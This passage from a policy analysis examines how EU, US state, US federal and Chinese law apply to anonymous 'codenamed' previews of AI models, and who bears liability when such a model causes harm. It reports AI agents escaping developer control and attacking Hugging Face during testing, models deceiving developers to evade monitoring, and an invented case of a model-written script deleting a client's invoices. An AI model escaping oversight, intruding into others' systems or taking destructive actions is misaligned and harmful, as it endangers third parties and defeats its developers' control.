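
Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, remove a model from the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's rights of access can extend to a model's weights, the servers it runs on and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the Commission's testers are doing. OpenRouter's ban on bypassing a stealth model's safety features would not prevent these tests, because the Commission would deal with the developer directly.

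The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August, three days after Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of formal requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. It is unclear whether Z.ai was among them. Neither group of requests is reported to have dealt with unnamed models.

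The summary is the only document that a provider cannot publish while previewing a model anonymously, so the second group of requests is the most relevant to this practice. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, even if it has broken no other rule.

Time would be a practical problem in a case like Ox Alpha. The preview lasted six days, but a company has at least 21 days to respond after the Commission sends its preliminary findings. The Commission can act faster through interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. No order could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

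The Commission then has to know whom to ask. It can demand information about a model only from the model's provider, and OpenRouter is not the provider. The AI Office could ask the platform informally or trace the model from its token counts, as outsiders did. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, so an insider could identify the provider. Companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about its provider, but the Act requires the complaint to include a point of contact for that provider. Customers of a stealth model don't have one, so they would have to use the Commission's general complaints tool instead.

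The AI Office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, although a panel of 60 independent experts supports them. If the recent pace continues, the office will have about two codenamed releases a month to watch as well as every named launch, so it will probably start with the models that could do the most damage.

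Some partner products would be easier to police than others. The 2026 amendments put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built into the largest search engines and online platforms, and the Union has designated Bing as one of these. If Microsoft repeated its February 2023 Bing launch in Europe today, the AI Office would supervise both OpenAI's model and Microsoft's product. For a coding assistant that runs another company's model, the AI Office is responsible for the model and a national authority for the assistant. The two would have to share information, since only one of them might have been told who developed the model.

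## United States and Chinese law

In the European Union, a developer's duties start when a model reaches the market. No US federal law sets such a date for AI models, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does. It requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a model, though a company could use an exception in the definition of "deploy" to avoid this requirement for an anonymous preview.

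### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that figure.) A company becomes a *frontier developer* when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it never releases anything. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a *large frontier developer* and has more duties. Large groups such as Xiaomi, Alibaba and Meituan have revenue well above that threshold. Z.ai's was far below it before the company listed its shares.

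California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can publish the same information in a system card instead. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, so in California the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are no longer purely voluntary.

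The report doesn't have to name the model. A developer could publish a report about "a new frontier model" on the day a codenamed preview opens, but readers would probably connect the two within hours, because the report must state the release date. The developer may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify each redaction. A company that wants to stay anonymous therefore needs its preview not to count as deployment.

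The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that skipped its report would face no fine under it.

### Whether a public preview is an evaluation

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", but excludes making it available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. No court is known to have interpreted this exception.

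Quasar Alpha, OpenAI's preview of GPT-4.1, shows how a developer might use it. The model ran on OpenRouter for about two weeks in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. The listing described it as a model offered to the community for feedback and disclosed that the provider logged prompts. Suppose OpenAI did the same today with a model above the threshold.

OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that this was an evaluation. The listing stated the purpose, access was free and temporary, and the logs gave OpenAI material for finding faults. The exception isn't limited to private tests or to a certain number of testers, and it doesn't require testers to be professionals, to sign a contract with the developer or to know who the developer is. The wording concerns the developer's purpose in making the model available, so the release could still be an evaluation if users only wanted to finish their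 work, just as a drug trial is still a trial when its patients want to get better.

The same sentence also supports an argument against OpenAI. Programmers who connect a codenamed model to a coding assistant are using it and combining it with other software, which is how the law describes deployment. Deciding whether a purpose is "primary" also means weighing it against the developer's other motives, and previews bring publicity and future customers. If every free release with a feedback form counted as an evaluation, a company could postpone its report by calling any launch a test, which would defeat the act's stated aim of giving the public timely information.

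The size of a preview is also evidence of whether it falls under the exception for developing or evaluating a model. Even at a million tokens per coding task, Ox Alpha's 23 trillion tokens would cover 23 million tasks, far more than a developer needs to find a rare fault. Z.ai could reply that it was testing its servers under load, but the exception does not cover testing servers.

A developer can claim the exception more easily when its data terms give users less privacy. A provider that trains on prompts has good evidence that it was developing the model. A provider that promises not to train on them, as Ox Alpha's did, can only say that it was evaluating the model, and would have to show that someone examined the results.

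A court would probably look at what the developer did with the preview. Internal plans to measure particular faults, and changes to the model afterwards, would support an argument by OpenAI that its preview was not a deployment. Marketing plans timed to the reveal would weaken that argument. On these facts, a preview like Quasar Alpha might or might not count as a deployment, and one on the scale of Ox Alpha probably would.

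The other two routes are easier to classify. A codenamed model on Arena fits the exception best, because visitors go there to compare answers and the developer receives their votes as results. A model in a partner's product is the weakest fit. OpenAI may well have first shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022 for evaluation, but once Bing's customers were using the model, Microsoft was running a product. A law like SB 53 would have required a report by the day those customers started using it.

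An exempt preview is still subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to report serious incidents. A large developer must also follow its own framework, and OpenAI's framework commits it to testing every frontier model it plans to deploy externally. OpenAI could try to argue that "deploy" has the same meaning there as in SB 53, in which case the exception would also release it from that commitment.

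### Models below the threshold

Many developers may never need the exception, because training their models takes too little computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays the statement that many took far less in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

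Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers all training, including reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts the same stages, so the numbers are comparable. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" is consistent with the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, exceeding the threshold.

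Nesov now guesses that the Opus 4 models used about 450 billion parameters at a time and saw about 60 tokens of text per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the first stage of training would take

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

This would leave just over a quarter of the allowance for later training. These figures are an outsider's guesses, but they show how a leading model can stay below the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so SB 53 would not have applied to Bing in 2023 either.

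If Anthropic previewed a model below the threshold under a codename, California's law would not require it to publish a report before the preview, when it revealed the model or later, though the company publishes system cards for its models anyway. Outsiders could not check that the model was below the threshold without first knowing which model it was.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to answer opponents, according to an analysis of the bill's final version (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). They excluded models below the computing threshold, raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. Changing the threshold now requires a new law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.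 *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, identifies which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices that will shape the law's effect (Ziosi, 2026).

A threshold based on measured ability would cover efficient models. Kaplan prefers tests of ability to any single training measure for a related purpose, deciding when companies should slow down. But a developer can't measure a model's ability before training it, and SB 53 requires the department to consider whether companies can work out in advance if the law will apply to them. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify the answer. Companies can estimate computing power before training, but outsiders would find it hard to verify. Benchmark results are easier for outsiders to check, provided they have a named model to test.

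### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released under its own name in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without them.

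According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, though OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. In the reported exchange, OpenAI did not claim that the model fell below the computing threshold.

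California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision on the complaint is known. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a separate matter, cyberattacks by the company's agents. OpenAI's position is defensible if the framework really was ambiguous, because SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. But the law has no such excuse for failing to comply with the framework. A company also has less reason to write clear rules beforehand if it can settle an ambiguity in a document it publishes with the model.

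The Midas Project could make its accusation because it had OpenAI's framework, a named model and a system card with a risk rating. If GPT-5.3-Codex had first appeared as a codenamed preview, the group would have had the framework but no model name or system card.

### Extending the law to training and evaluation

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and that the attack triggered no duty under the act. OpenAI had opposed an earlier bill that would have required safety tests before release, and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

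Extending the law this way would make the meaning of "deploy" less important, because a preview would fall under the act whether it counted as a release or an evaluation. But OpenAI asked only that developers monitor models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Developers would not have to tell a preview's users anything.

In November, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended much stricter AI safety rules for California. The state would set the standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Outsiders would therefore test a codenamed preview before its release. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*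 adds that the state might assign the testers so that developers could not choose them. These are only recommendations, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use California's computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of deployment, with small differences. The Illinois details below come from a version of the bill that predates the governor's signature (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and from two reports on it.

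| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Purposes that don't count as deployment | Developing or evaluating | Developing or evaluating | Researching, developing or evaluating |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |
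| Company must register with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois exception includes the word "researching", which California's does not. A company that wanted to study how people use a model, without measuring the model itself, could therefore claim the exception a little more easily in Illinois.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a statement of its identity, owners and contacts. A codenamed preview that New Yorkers can use is arguably operating there, whatever its purpose, so the rule could apply even if the preview does not count as deployment. The state would then have on file the developer's name and every name under which it does business, but not necessarily the model's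 codename. OpenAI, for example, did no business under the name Quasar Alpha, which referred only to a model.

These duties do not apply to platforms. Companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. OpenRouter has nothing to file, even though it knows who is behind every codename. A partner that puts an unannounced model in its product would have nothing to file either, unless it also trains frontier models.

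Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. To do this properly, the auditor would have to ask whether the developer had run any codenamed previews and why it had classed them as evaluations. This makes the audit the most practical check on the exception in any of the three laws, although it comes up to a year late.

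Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law and that private citizens can't sue. New York's act also creates no private right to sue.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' approach, arguing that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. The argument is weaker for previews, because the states let developers initially decide when transparency starts.

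### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government reviews some models before release, under rules it has not made public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which the government and chosen "trusted partners" can get secure access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, advised developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their launch schedules.

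*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the most detailed account of the US framework for regulating AI models. A classified benchmarking process decides which models the framework covers, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the threshold is secret. Under the order, the framework may not be read as a licensing system. Officials told companies at a White House meeting on 4 August that models with public weights were exempt for now.

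More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials had previewed the framework to selected companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

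Public information about the framework suggests that it is designed to give trusted partners early access to a model before launch, but does not allow anonymous previews. If a partner put the model in a search engine, as Microsoft did, the public would be using it, so the review period should already be over. A codenamed preview on OpenRouter would also be a public release in the ordinary sense. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the review as coming "prior to broader release", a looser phrase that might let a company argue for a small first release, but not for one open to anyone with an account.

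A preview needs no review if the model scores below the secret threshold, and outsiders can't tell which models do. A company that plans to publish a model's weights later might also be able to claim the exemption for open models, even though the weights would be unavailable during the preview. Z.ai's Ox Alpha was in preview for six days while its weights were unpublished.

Government review of new models in the United States is only partly voluntary. At the end of June the government asked OpenAI to restrict the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access one customer at a time, according to 高. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security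 risk. An American developer that ran a secret public preview of a model with strong hacking abilities during such a review would risk much more than breaking a voluntary promise.

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor models during both training and deployment, with outside auditors and board oversight. Because it covers both stages, a company can't avoid it by calling a preview a test. The signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In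 The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and it has no enforcement mechanism. Neither the accord nor any published part of the framework requires a developer to tell users whose model they are using.

### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about a model of any size. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices.

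A reseller that advertises Gemini 2.5 Flash but serves a cheaper model makes a false statement about what it sells. This is the simplest case, although the FTC would struggle to find sellers who conceal their identities.

Cursor's silence about the Kimi base of Composer 2 is a harder case. The FTC treats omissions as deceptive when they make a true statement misleading. Calling the model Cursor's own was at least partly true, because Cursor did most of the computing. But the omission would have affected the choice of customers who avoid Chinese models, and the FTC's best witness would be a business customer with a written policy against using them.

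An anonymous preview is probably not deceptive about who made the model, because the platform says that it is withholding the name. Saying nothing at all is also difficult to attack as deception. In a 1984 case against the tractor maker International Harvester, the FTC said that it would normally judge pure omissions, unlike half-truths, as possible unfairness. An unfair practice must cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Customers can avoid the risk of a codenamed model by choosing another one from the same menu.

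If OpenRouter or OpenCode misdescribed what Ox Alpha's provider did with prompts, however, it made a false claim about something users cared about, and its duty to keep the developer's name secret would be no defence.

For a first violation of Section 5, the FTC generally obtains an order to stop and can collect fines, of more than $50,000 per violation, only if the company breaks that order. An investigation can still reveal information that companies would not volunteer. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has opened one into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and executives' testimony. The inquiry followed the Hugging Face attack and is not known to concern previews, but by demanding documents, the FTC could learn within a few weeks which company was behind a codenamed model.

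### Bans on Chinese models in government

Several American governments forbid their staff to use certain Chinese AI products. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and a defence law passed that December ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. These rules name a company or an app, so an official who opened Ox Alpha in August 2026 could not have matched it to anything on a banned list.

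The Commerce Department's placement of Z.ai on the Entity List doesn't fill the gap, because the list restricts exports of American technology to listed companies but does not forbid Americans to use their products.

Federal purchasing rules offer some protection, since agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed a security review, and a free preview would not have passed one. A breach is more likely to happen informally, when a contractor's programmer picks a free model from the menu of an approved coding assistant and sends government code to a company that the agency has banned. The developer's identity is revealed only after its servers have received the code. The programmer could also be violating OpenRouter's ban on legally protected data.

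Agencies can close this gap without new law by banning models whose developer is unknown. They could enforce the ban by blocking OpenRouter's *Stealth* catalogue, as long as the coding assistant passes on the *Stealth* label. The ban could not catch a model like Composer 2, whose developer attribution was accurate but incomplete.

### Registration in China

China requires companies to register public AI services before launch, so an anonymous preview would be much harder to run there than in the United States. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots, must go through a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The measures explicitly define providers to include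 companies that offer their models through an API, so releasing a model through a gateway does not avoid these requirements.

The assessment concentrates on the model's output. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and have human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers checked must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set that it should. These tests are aimed mainly at political and other illegal content, so a pass gives little information about the dangers that SB 53 covers, such as loss of control or help with weapons.

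Registration identifies the developer to the regulator and to the public. The CAC publishes the name of each registered model, the company behind it and a registration number. Since April 2024 it has also told companies whose apps use a registered model to display the model's name and number prominently or on the product's details page. No American or European rule requires this. If the Chinese rule had applied to Microsoft in February 2023, the company would have had to name GPT-4 in Bing.

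The measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese model that first appears on a foreign platform therefore needs no registration for the preview, even if the developer, its staff and its servers are all in China. This makes OpenRouter a convenient place for a Chinese company to test a model before its assessment in China is complete. None of the companies is known to have given this as a reason, and their interest in foreign customers would be enough to explain the choice.

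The boundary is less clear if people in China can reach the foreign platform. A developer that knew it was receiving many requests from the mainland might count as offering the service there. If the service is treated as foreign, the CAC can have it blocked. Chinese regulators have other ways to influence a company based in Beijing or Shanghai, so they may not need to settle the question.

Rules in a developer's home market can also affect its previews abroad. Ox Alpha gave censored answers on some Chinese political subjects even on an American platform, perhaps because Z.ai had trained one model for both markets. Foreign users got answers shaped by Chinese content rules, but not the registration notice that would have told users in China whose model it was.

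China's Personal Information Protection Law has a wider reach than the AI measures because it applies to any handling of personal data inside China, including data about foreigners. Before handling the data, a company that decides how to use it must tell people its name and contact details, with limited exceptions. It is not public where Z.ai processed the prompts that people sent to Ox Alpha. If Z.ai processed them in China and for its own purposes, the model's foreign users had a right under Chinese law to know the company's name from the first day.

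## Who answers when something goes wrong

AI laws in the European Union, US states and China mostly govern what developers publish or file with officials. A person who loses money because of an unnamed model has to find out who is responsible, then rely on contracts and ordinary liability law.

### Six days with an unnamed model

In an invented case modelled on Ox Alpha, a freelance programmer maintains a client's billing system. A free model with a codename appears in the programmer's coding assistant, and the programmer uses it through an OpenRouter account until the preview ends six days later. The assistant sends the model some of the client's code with each request. On the last day, the assistant runs a clean-up script that the model wrote. The script deletes three months of invoices, and the client spends $40,000 rebuilding them.

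| Party | What it knows during the preview | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Who maintains its billing system, but perhaps not that an AI model wrote any of the code | The programmer |
| Programmer | The codename, the data terms in the listing and what the model wrote | The assistant's maker and OpenRouter |
| Maker of the coding assistant | Sometimes the developer's name, as Kilo apparently did with Pony Alpha | Its users, OpenRouter and perhaps the developer |
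| OpenRouter | The developer's name and the programmer's account | Both of them, but not the client |
| Developer | The model's exact version, and the prompts and answers if it keeps them | OpenRouter |

The client knows about the damage but not its cause, which the developer could study if it knew about the damage. A complaint has to go from the client to the programmer, then to OpenRouter, then to the developer, and OpenRouter has not promised in its terms or its stealth licence to pass complaints along.

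If the model's developer is revealed on the sixth day, the programmer knows which company to contact. This doesn't help the client unless the programmer admits to having used the model, and the programmer has good reasons not to.

### Who carries the loss

The client will first turn to the programmer, the only party it has a contract with. The programmer would struggle to defend letting an unknown model's script run on live data, and may also have broken a confidentiality clause by sending the code to a third party.

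The programmer can then claim against OpenRouter, but will recover very little. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) make users "solely responsible" for choosing a model, checking its output and any loss of data. OpenRouter supplies the service "as is" and caps its liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A user who wins in arbitration gets at least $1,000, which is 2.5% of the programmer's loss. New York law governs the contract, and courts there don't enforce such caps against gross negligence, but that would be hard to prove against a company that passed on requests as advertised.

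Claims above $10,000 go to an arbitrator in New York. Users also give up class actions, so programmers harmed by the same fault would each have to bring a separate case.

The client never accepted OpenRouter's terms, so it could sue OpenRouter in court without a cap on damages. But the programmer has promised to defend OpenRouter and pay its losses and legal fees in any claim connected with the programmer's use of the service. The stealth licence makes the programmer's position worse, because the programmer promised to have the client's consent but never asked for it, and may also have broken the ban on using a stealth model for a third party. The programmer could end up paying both the client's $40,000 and OpenRouter's legal fees.

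If the assistant's maker holds the OpenRouter account and offers the model to its own customers, the maker gives the promises and owes the indemnity instead. It then has to recover what it can from the programmer under its own terms.

OpenRouter's listings say that it only "routes requests", which supports its case that it did not make the product, but it also agreed to hide the maker's name, and a court might give that some weight. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person who cannot identify a responsible company in the Union can ask the distributor to name one. A distributor that fails to do so within a month is itself liable. Whether a gateway counts as a distributor is untested. Only individuals can claim, and lost business data doesn't count, so the client would get nothing under the directive,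 though a hobbyist whose family photos the model deleted might be compensated.

The developer has the strongest position. OpenRouter makes model providers "third-party beneficiaries" of several clauses in its terms, including the indemnity and the limit on liability, so the developer can rely on a user's promises even though the user has no right to learn its name. How much this protects the developer is arguable, because the limit on liability, as written, covers only OpenRouter and its staff, affiliates and agents.

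The client has no contract with the developer, so no cap limits that claim either. But the client would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would blame the programmer. Many American courts also reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. If nobody has revealed the developer's name, the client can sue an unidentified "Doe" and ask the court to order OpenRouter to disclose it, but doing so could easily cost more than $40,000.

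Developers that release previews under their own names offer no better terms. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI provides alpha, preview and beta services as is, and does not promise that customers' content will be secure or won't be lost. It also excludes these services from its *indemnity*, a promise to cover a customer's losses when someone else sues. For OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, the indemnity covers claims that the model's output infringed intellectual property, so it would not have covered deleted invoices. But if a preview model copied another company's code and that company sued, the customer would have no indemnity from OpenAI.

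Microsoft has long supplied previews on its Azure cloud service "with all faults" and outside its limited warranty, and limited compensation for a free service to $10 in its consumer agreement. A Bing user in February 2023 knew which company to complain to but could expect even less money than the programmer. Knowing which company is responsible matters most to outsiders like the client, who never agreed to its terms, and matters less than the terms themselves to people who accepted them.

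### Reporting an incident without a name

The United States has no general federal law requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA explained in September 2026. Existing rules apply only in particular situations. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. The state laws could affect the client if the billing code contained customers' details. The client might then have to consider whether sending those details to the unnamed developer was a breach, and it could not tell customers who had received them.

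The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duty covers any of a developer's frontier models, so it applies whether or not a preview counts as deployment.

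Few incidents qualify. Property damage counts only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it, and the script would have to cause 25,000 losses the size of this client's to reach that figure. The other categories involve death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and users of a preview could not observe that deception.

The act does not require platforms or product makers to report incidents. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so if OpenRouter does not pass complaints on to the developer, that period may never begin.

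Members of the public may also report incidents through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The act lists four items for a report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The model's name is not among them, so a person can report a codenamed model. The description could include the codename, the platform and the reply's reference number, which OpenRouter might be able to trace.

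It is harder for the user to explain why the incident qualifies, because they can't know whether a codenamed model is above the act's computing threshold. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The act gives the office no express power to make a gateway identify a developer, although the attorney general can issue subpoenas. The act's whistleblower protections also don't cover a gateway's staff, who may be the only people outside the developer able to link a complaint to it.

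The EU's AI Act covers smaller harms. Its definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property" and sets no minimum sum (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025), and filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing. A separate duty covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty does not address the rules for general-purpose models.

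A developer can file the European form even if the model's name is not public, because it knows which model it is reporting. Users have no equivalent form and would have to report the model by its codename through the Commission's general complaints tool. If the model does not carry systemic risk, its developer does not have to report an incident under this rule, however large the damage.

Companies can also disclose more than the law requires. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The framework followed the attack on Hugging Face, which is now the subject of a lawsuit.

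### California's suit over an unreleased model

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for harm its models did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing. The attack involved two models, one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that outsiders still don't know exactly which models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 and described the other only as an "even more capable pre-release model". The state could sue over a model with no public name because OpenAI had admitted that the agents were its own.

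The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. The state alleges under unfair competition law that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and allowed its agents into other organisations' systems. It argues under public nuisance law that unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people.

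Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, removed their safeguards for experiments, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

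OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The argument about other labs could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also hurt the company by showing that the problem was foreseeable.

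California wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, so the court orders and any surrender of profits would matter far more. No court has ruled on the claims.

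If California wins, developers will find it harder to argue that they owe outsiders nothing until they release a model. Xiaomi called Hunter Alpha an early test build, and the foreseeability argument could apply to such a build if it harmed strangers.

Other parts of the case would be harder to apply to a preview. California relies on OpenAI's public assurances about its testing, but a developer that hides its name may have made no promises about the codenamed model. A problem with one client's invoices would not amount to a public nuisance, although a security hole that a model wrote into thousands of programs might. The user of a preview also chose the model and let it act, whereas Hugging Face had agreed to nothing.

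The programmer's client wouldn't collect any money from a victory like this either. Civil penalties go to public authorities, and private plaintiffs can't claim damages under California's unfair competition law. They can recover only money or property that the defendant took from them, and nobody pays for a free preview. The client would also struggle to get evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and a small business has much less leverage than a state.

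### Five remedies, tested on Bing and Ox Alpha

Each of the following remedies is inferred from an existing rule or practice for something else. Nobody appears to have proposed any of them specifically for anonymous previews.

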